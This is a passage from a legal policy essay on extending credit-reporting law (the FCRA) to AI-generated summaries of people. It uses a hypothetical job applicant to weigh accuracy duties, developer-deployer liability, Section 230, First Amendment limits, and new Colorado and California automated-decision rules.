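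Technical standards are better for requirements that engineers can state precisely. The credit bureaus' standard for public records is a good model because it sets minimum identifiers and requires updates at least every 90 days. An AI standard could set the minimum identifiers for a claim about someone's criminal history, the maximum age of a saved web page and the contents of a log. It could not settle everything, since a 90-day limit would still let a system report a conviction that a court expunged last week.

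Auditors could check whether a deployer follows its own procedures. They would read a sample of logs, trace damaging claims back to their sources and ask the system about volunteers about whom they already know the facts. The list of volunteers would have to be secret and change regularly, or the deployer could tune its system to those people. An auditor that depends on the deployer for its next contract also has a reason to be lenient.

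These tools work best together. A standard can set the minimum, an audit can show whether the system meets it in practice, and a presumption in court can reward deployers that comply. None of them should give full immunity, because deployers will sometimes learn of faults that the standard's drafters did not consider.

### Dividing the duty between developer and deployer

In the Munich case, Google had both developed the system and offered it to users. According to PPC Land, the court held Google responsible as the "provider", a term it took from the European Union's AI Act, though it did not base its decision on that act. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, thinks the ruling depended on control and that the same principle applies to any company that places a generative system between itself and the public. He points to related decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and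 Hamm. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the principle remains unsettled.

It is harder to tell who has control when one company develops the model and another uses it in a recruiting product. Andrews's idea that duties belong with whoever can verify the information suggests a workable way to divide those duties between the two companies.

| Task | Developer of the model | Deployer of the product |
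|---|---|---|
| Identity | Train the model to keep namesakes apart and to abstain | Ask users for identifiers and set thresholds for the product's use |
| Sources | Make the model respect the labels on passages | Choose reliable sites and label whom each page describes |
| Testing | Publish merger and abstention rates for each version | Test the whole product on the kinds of people it will describe |
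| Changes | Warn deployers before replacing a model | Repeat the tests before switching |
| Complaints | Investigate faults that several deployers report | Receive complaints, fix the product and pass on model faults |

The logs can often show who caused an error. If every passage was clearly about the applicant and the model still added a theft, the developer's model failed. If the deployer's search supplied an unlabeled story about another Keller, the deployer is more likely at fault. If the passages were labeled but confusing, both may have contributed.

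Keller may not know which model the product uses, so he should be able to hold the deployer responsible, and the deployer can recover its costs from the developer under their contract. The deployer also has to spot-check the answers its own customers see. It can't meet its own duty by trusting the developer's published test results, just as RentGrow couldn't assume that its vendor's court records were complete.

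This arrangement depends on developers and deployers being in contact. A developer that lets anyone download its model may not know who runs it and cannot warn them all about a fault. It can still publish test results with each version, but the deployer must handle later testing and complaints by itself. A deployer that can't do that should choose a product design that leaves out damaging claims about people.

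## Whether the whole regime should apply

An accuracy duty would borrow one part of the FCRA and leave out the rest. The manager in Columbus could still look Keller up without his permission and turn him down without telling him why. The argument for applying the whole act starts from how closely an AI summary resembles a background report:

1. Employers, landlords and lenders use person summaries for the same decisions as background reports.
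2. Person summaries contain the same kinds of errors.
3. The person described can't see or correct them.
4. Cases that are alike should have the same rules.

### How often employers use AI summaries

Surveys show that AI is common in hiring, but not that managers ask chatbots about applicants. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a MyPerfectResume survey of 1,000 American hiring managers. For *Know Before You Hire* (2026), the screening company iprospectcheck surveyed 1,500 managers and company owners and found AI in "close to a third of hiring processes". The figures may differ partly because the first counts employers and the second counts hiring processes. A company that uses AI to fill one opening in ten counts as an employer that uses AI, but only one of its ten hiring processes involves it.

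The closest figure comes from a survey by Resume Genius, a résumé service, in which 35 percent of hiring managers listed "background checks and verification" among their uses of AI. That could mean typing an applicant's name into a chatbot, or ordering a report from a screening company that uses AI, which the FCRA already covers. All three companies do business in the job market and have some reason to publish striking numbers about it. None of their surveys is about landlords.

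Court cases don't supply the missing evidence, because an applicant who gets no notice has nothing to sue over. A better survey would ask managers anonymously whether they had entered the name of the last person they rejected into an AI system. Until someone runs that survey, the claim that AI summaries inform the same decisions as consumer reports is plausible but unproven.

### Errors the person cannot see

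The claim about errors is better supported. Robert McBride's case, from 2020, shows that someone could lose a job because of a summary before ChatGPT existed. *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, L.P* (Richardson, 2022) recounts his allegations against the company behind PublicData.com, which sells about 50 million searches and reports a year. The company collected criminal records, removed details such as how each case ended, and put in its own "internally created summaries". The report a prospective employer received on McBride suggested that he had been convicted of every offense listed, although prosecutors had dropped several of the charges, and he did not get the job.

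An AI system that mentions Keller's arrest and leaves out his acquittal makes the same mistake. It can also attach another man's record to him, as screening companies do. The main difference is that an AI system can fabricate information, whereas PublicData.com started from a real court record, which if anything strengthens the case for regulation.

McBride found out what the report contained only by suing the employer and obtaining it as evidence. Keller is better off in one respect, because he can ask the same chatbot about himself for free and request a correction. But unless he knows that the manager asked about him, he probably won't do either in time to save the job.

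The weakest step in the argument is the claim that because AI systems that summarize people resemble consumer reporting agencies, they should follow identical rules. The manager could also learn about Keller from a newspaper's online archive. Newspapers make mistakes, sometimes confuse people who share a name, and don't tell Keller who has read about him. If resemblance were enough, the FCRA should cover newspapers too, which hardly anyone wants.

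The argument would be stronger if it were based on the purpose of each duty. The accuracy duty addresses the risk of error, which chatbots also pose. The notice duty addresses decisions made in secret, such as those a manager makes after consulting a chatbot. The permissible-purpose rule addresses the trade in files on private people. A company that sells profiles to recruiters is part of that trade, but a general-purpose chatbot mostly is not.

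### What full coverage would do to a chatbot

Full coverage would mean treating every answer about a named person as a consumer report, no matter who asks. The U.S. Code allows a reporting agency to supply a report "under the following circumstances and no other". The list in section 604 (reproduced on govinfo) includes employment, insurance, certain government licenses and a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the subject of the report started. The table applies this list to seven chatbot users.

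| Who asks | Could the chatbot answer? |
|---|---|
| The manager, about Keller | Yes, with Keller's written permission |
| A landlord, about an applicant for an apartment | Yes |
| A parent, about a babysitter she wants to employ | Yes, with the babysitter's written permission |
| Keller, about himself | Yes, on his own written instructions |
| A neighbor, about Keller | No |
| A patient, about a surgeon's malpractice suits | Probably not, because the patient started the transaction |
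| A voter, about a senator's past | No |

The rule would prevent a nosy neighbor from asking about Keller, but it would also block people who have good reasons to ask about the surgeon or the senator.

The deployer would also have to check who is asking. Under section 607(a), users must identify themselves and certify their purpose, and the agency must make a reasonable effort to verify both before it gives a new user a report (U.S. Code). Thomson Reuters did something similar for CLEAR, whose customers were businesses and agencies with contracts. A chatbot's deployer would have to do it for anyone who typed in a name. It would then hold a verified record of who had asked about whom and why, which would create another privacy problem.

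Age limits would change what an AI system's answers could include. Under the U.S. Code, bankruptcies drop out of reports after ten years. Most other negative items, including arrests that did not lead to a conviction, generally drop out after seven. Criminal convictions have no federal age limit, and none of the limits apply to reports for jobs that pay $75,000 or more. If the police arrested Keller in 2021 and a jury acquitted him, a report for the night-shift job would normally have to omit the arrest starting in 2028. The 2019 theft conviction could stay in reports indefinitely, even if it was someone else's and nobody had noticed the error.

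Complying with these limits is manageable for the vendor of a recruiting tool, which can label each negative fact with its date and filter out the old ones. In a public chatbot, the same filter would delete a banker's old bankruptcy from an answer about the history of his bank.

The full act suits recruiting tools reasonably well but chatbots badly. A chatbot deployer that faced all three rules would probably stop answering questions about people, since that costs less than verifying millions of users. A vendor that sells profiles to employers can't stop providing them, because they are its product. But it already knows its customers, and they can get the applicant's permission along with the application.

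### The bargain of 1970

In return for their new duties, the reporting agencies could keep compiling files and gained partial protection from lawsuits. Senator Proxmire said in a speech that this practice of compiling files "will have to continue" as long as the country had its system of consumer credit and insurance (quoted in Wu, Mancini and colleagues, 2023, comments for the National Consumer Law Center).

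Section 610(e) protects consumer reporting agencies against defamation suits. According to the U.S. Code's *Conditions and form of disclosure to consumers* (2024), it also covers suits for invasion of privacy and negligence, and it protects furnishers and report users as well. Giving agencies this protection in exchange for opening their files was sensible, because every file they had to open could otherwise have become evidence against them.

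Keller would benefit from this trade. He would lose a defamation claim he was unlikely to bring, since he would probably never have heard of the AI answer, and he could still sue under the FCRA.

A chatbot's deployer would get a worse bargain than the credit bureaus did. Section 610(e) limits defamation suits only when they are based on what people learn through the act's disclosures. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a murderer, found out by asking it who he was. An American who did the same could argue that the section doesn't apply, and then sue for defamation as well as under the FCRA. The deployer would take on all the duties of a reporting agency and get only part of the protection. To offer deployers the bargain the bureaus got, Congress would have to rewrite the section, and people who find false answers by themselves would lose a right to sue that they have now.

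### Section 230 and whose words they are

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, the basis for the *Zeran* ruling on users' posts, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. People-search sites have used it against FCRA claims, arguing that they merely organize public records. According to Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims*, McBride's case was the first in which a federal appeals court ruled on that argument.

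The trial court had accepted it and dismissed the suit, but the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and three other states, revived all four claims in November 2022. Richardson handled them in two pairs.

One pair of claims had nothing to do with publishing. McBride and two other plaintiffs said the company had refused to show them their own files. A duty to show people their own files does not treat the company as a publisher, because it does not require the company to show the files to anyone else. McBride also said the company had not obtained certifications from employers. That duty applies whether or not the report contains anything wrong, and Section 230 covers only claims that depend on improper content.

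The other two claims concerned accuracy. Richardson did not decide whether they treated the company as a publisher, because he found that the company had itself helped to develop the information. A company does so if it "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. According to the complaint, the records that the company received about McBride were correct but became misleading when it removed the outcomes and added its own summaries. Richardson compared this to making a ransom note from letters cut out of a magazine, which is not editing the magazine. He assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and did not decide whether the company was a reporting agency.

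Applied to AI answers about Keller, the test depends on where the error came from.

| AI answer | Source of the error | Would Section 230 bar a claim about accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Merges two accurate pages about different men | The system | Probably not |
| Invents a prison term | The system | Probably not |
| Omits an acquittal that the page mentions | The system | Probably not; this is closest to McBride's report |
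| Restates a newspaper's false story in new words | The newspaper | Contested |
| Shows a link and an excerpt from that story | The newspaper | Probably yes |

A deployer would argue that the system only rearranges facts from other people's pages in response to a user's question, much as a search engine shows excerpts. This argument has some force when the system repeats a false story that was already on a page, but very little when it describes two men as one person, because no page contained that claim.

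Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. A recent advertising case, *Bouck v. Meta*, lends this view some support. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss claims based on the theory that Meta's generative AI tools can make the company a "creator" of unlawful ads. Katten stresses that the court had to assume the allegations were true and that its ruling does not bind other courts.

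The strongest opposition to *Henderson* comes from the law professor Eric Goldman, who in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230* (2022) calls the opinion "terrible" and says it does "extensive damage" to the statute. He expected the Supreme Court to do even more damage in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the Court decided that case in 2023 without ruling on Section 230. The opinion does raise a difficulty, because many websites shorten and rewrite what others send them, and the line between editing a text and changing its substance is not sharp. But in most cases, a system that writes every sentence itself is clearly doing more than editing.

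Congress can also remove the obstacle of Section 230, because it is an ordinary statute. A federal law that put an accuracy duty on AI deployers could state that Section 230 does not apply. A state can't do this, so a state law would depend on courts agreeing that the AI-generated text is the deployer's own.

### The First Amendment

Congress can't override the First Amendment by statute. Two Supreme Court decisions point in different directions, partly because one concerns false statements and the other concerns true ones.

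*Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) arose after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reporting company, told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A former Greenmoss employee had actually filed, and a high school student whom Dun & Bradstreet paid to read court papers had confused the two. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 plus $300,000 in punitive damages.

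The Supreme Court let the award stand without proof of actual malice. Five justices agreed on the result, though only three joined the lead opinion. Those three reasoned that the report was not about a matter of public concern, because it served the business interests of the company and its customers and went to five subscribers who had agreed not to pass it on.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of records that showed which drugs individual doctors prescribed. Drug companies could not use the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but researchers and others could still get them. The Court objected that the law singled out one kind of message and one kind of speaker. The majority treated "the creation and dissemination of information" as speech, even when the information is pharmacy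 records.

An answer about Keller shares features with both a credit report and a newspaper. It is close to the Greenmoss report because the system writes it for one person, about a private man's suitability for a job, and perhaps nobody else will ever see it. But anyone can ask the same question, and the manager has not promised to keep the answer confidential. The same chatbot also answers questions about senators, and its answers about their conduct in office concern the public as much as a newspaper article does. A court would therefore have trouble categorizing the whole product and would probably look at the particular answer.

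The kind of rule matters at least as much. *Greenmoss* is about liability for false statements, so it supports an accuracy duty but gives much less support to a rule that forbids true statements. Under full coverage, a chatbot could not tell a neighbor about a real conviction that the local paper is free to print. Like Vermont's law, full coverage would restrict true information based on who supplies it and why the recipient wants it. The permissible-purpose rule and the age limits are easier to defend for a company that sells reports to employers under contract, because its reports look much more like Dun & Bradstreet's.

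Even an accuracy duty would let public figures such as Robby Starbuck win lawsuits without proving actual malice, which a court could see as a way around the rule that protects the press. Congress could avoid this problem by limiting the duty to answers about private individuals, or to answers about public figures that someone used to decide on a job, loan or home.

### Colorado and California

Colorado and California have rules starting on January 1, 2027 that regulate automated decisions rather than descriptions of people. Even if the Columbus warehouse were in Denver or Los Angeles, these rules would do little about the chatbot's answer.

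The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law on May 14, 2026, covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about employment, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care or essential government services. It replaces a 2024 act on AI, according to the General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). An employer that uses such technology must give notice beforehand, which it can do with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the technology's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong personal data and request human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

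A Match Score like Eightfold's would generally fall under this law if the employer relied on it. The applicant could correct a wrong job title but not the score, because the law does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

However, the act exempts a chatbot that answers consumers' questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its use policy forbids them. OpenAI's terms for individuals already contain such a ban. The act also exempts a tool that someone uses "solely to summarize" or organize information for human review. A manager in Denver who read about the theft and rejected Keller would therefore probably have no duties to him under this law. The act is more lenient than *Kidd*, under which a written ban alone is not enough.

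Enforcement will be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The implementing rules were still in draft at a hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that companies have too little time. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding and asks for at least a year after the final rules are issued. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

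Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI sued in April over the 2024 act and that enforcement is suspended. It is unclear how far this affects the new act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, wrote on November 20 that companies still had to comply by January 1.

California's rules, which are regulations under its consumer privacy act, cover fewer companies, because a business has to exceed one of three thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. They also cover fewer decisions. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that no one with the knowledge and authority to change the result reviews the output. The rules don't cover a manager who reads a paragraph about Keller, weighs it and decides for herself.

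These rules may well cover an employer that never opens the applications at the bottom of a ranked list. The employer would have to tell applicants in advance that it uses a ranking system and explain afterward how the system handled their data. It would generally also have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer, unless the tool only assesses whether someone can do the job and works without unlawful discrimination.

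Both states have concentrated on scores and rankings, which leaves a gap in their rules for prose. Yet one false sentence about a theft can determine a decision as surely as a low score. A lawyer for Keller could argue that deciding two men are the same person is an "inference", a word that appears in another Colorado exemption for summaries. But the exemption for tools that only summarize would still be an obstacle.

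### Bills in Congress

Congress may stop states from closing that gap. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would ban certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

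That wording would probably leave most of Colorado's act in place, since the act mainly covers how employers and others use a system. Its documentation duties for developers are at greater risk. A state law requiring deployers to check identities before attributing a conviction to someone would also regulate use, though a company could argue that it can't comply without changing its model.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A general duty of care could cover false statements about people, but a bill aimed at unsafe models is unlikely to spell out what a company owes Thomas Keller. Neither draft is known to have become law or to amend the FCRA. If Congress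 overrode the state laws without replacing them with protections for individuals, Keller would be left with the current FCRA and defamation law.

### Four options

Hardly anyone argues that every part of the FCRA should apply to every AI answer. People's actual positions are closer to the other rows of the table.

| Option | Who is protected | What is forbidden | Who pays | Who holds it, or comes closest |
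|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage of all person summaries | Everyone described | Answers without a permissible purpose; old negative facts; careless procedures | Deployers, and users who lose answers and anonymity | No known advocate for chatbots |
| Coverage of products sold or used for eligibility decisions | Applicants, tenants and borrowers | Supplying a report without certification; rejecting someone without notice | Vendors and their business customers | Kistler and Bhaumik; the CFPB in 2024; Wu and colleagues on data brokers |
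| Accuracy and dispute duties alone | Everyone described, or all private individuals | Careless procedures; ignoring a valid dispute | Deployers, and users who get fewer answers | James Andrews; Volokh's notice rule covers part of it |
| Defamation and negligence law | People who discover a false statement and can afford to sue | Nothing in advance; a company pays damages if it loses | The person described, until they win | Volokh and Bambauer on how existing law applies |

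The words "sold or used" obscure a disagreement about whether the law should cover a company only when it sells a product for eligibility decisions, or also when a customer uses the product that way. Wu and colleagues wanted the CFPB to cover data brokers in either case, and they called the limits in *Kidd* and *Zabriskie* "judicially created barriers". They preferred the FCRA to other privacy laws because it applies nationwide, lets individuals sue, and protects both privacy and accuracy. The Consumer Data Industry Association opposed the CFPB's similar proposal.

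If use alone triggered coverage, OpenAI's ban would make no difference, and the company could avoid coverage only by refusing to write about people. Basing coverage on what a product is sold for avoids this problem and fits the cases against Spokeo and Instant Checkmate. But it would not help Keller, because nobody sold the manager an applicant-screening product.

Accuracy and dispute duties would help Keller more. They also withstand the legal objections best, because they mainly restrict false statements and the errors are usually the system's own. However, Keller can't dispute an answer he doesn't know about. Defamation law has the same weakness and does even less to prevent errors, but it already exists and leaves chatbots free to answer the voter and the patient.

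The options can be combined. Vendors that sell profiles or scores for eligibility decisions could have all the duties, while public chatbots and search pages would have to be accurate and give people a way to dispute errors. The employer could provide the notice. Lenders already have to disclose the nature of such information if a rejected borrower asks. Congress could extend that rule to employers and landlords and require them to give notice even if the applicant doesn't ask.

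The manager would then have to tell Keller that she had turned him down partly because of an AI answer about a theft conviction, and ideally she would send him a copy of the answer. The chatbot would not have to verify anyone's identity, and the neighbor could keep asking. The warehouse would only have to add a few lines to its rejection email.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce. A manager who ignores a chatbot's terms may ignore this duty too, and Keller can't easily prove that she looked him up. But she would be taking a risk, because her question and the answer may still be in her chat history when his lawyer asks for it.
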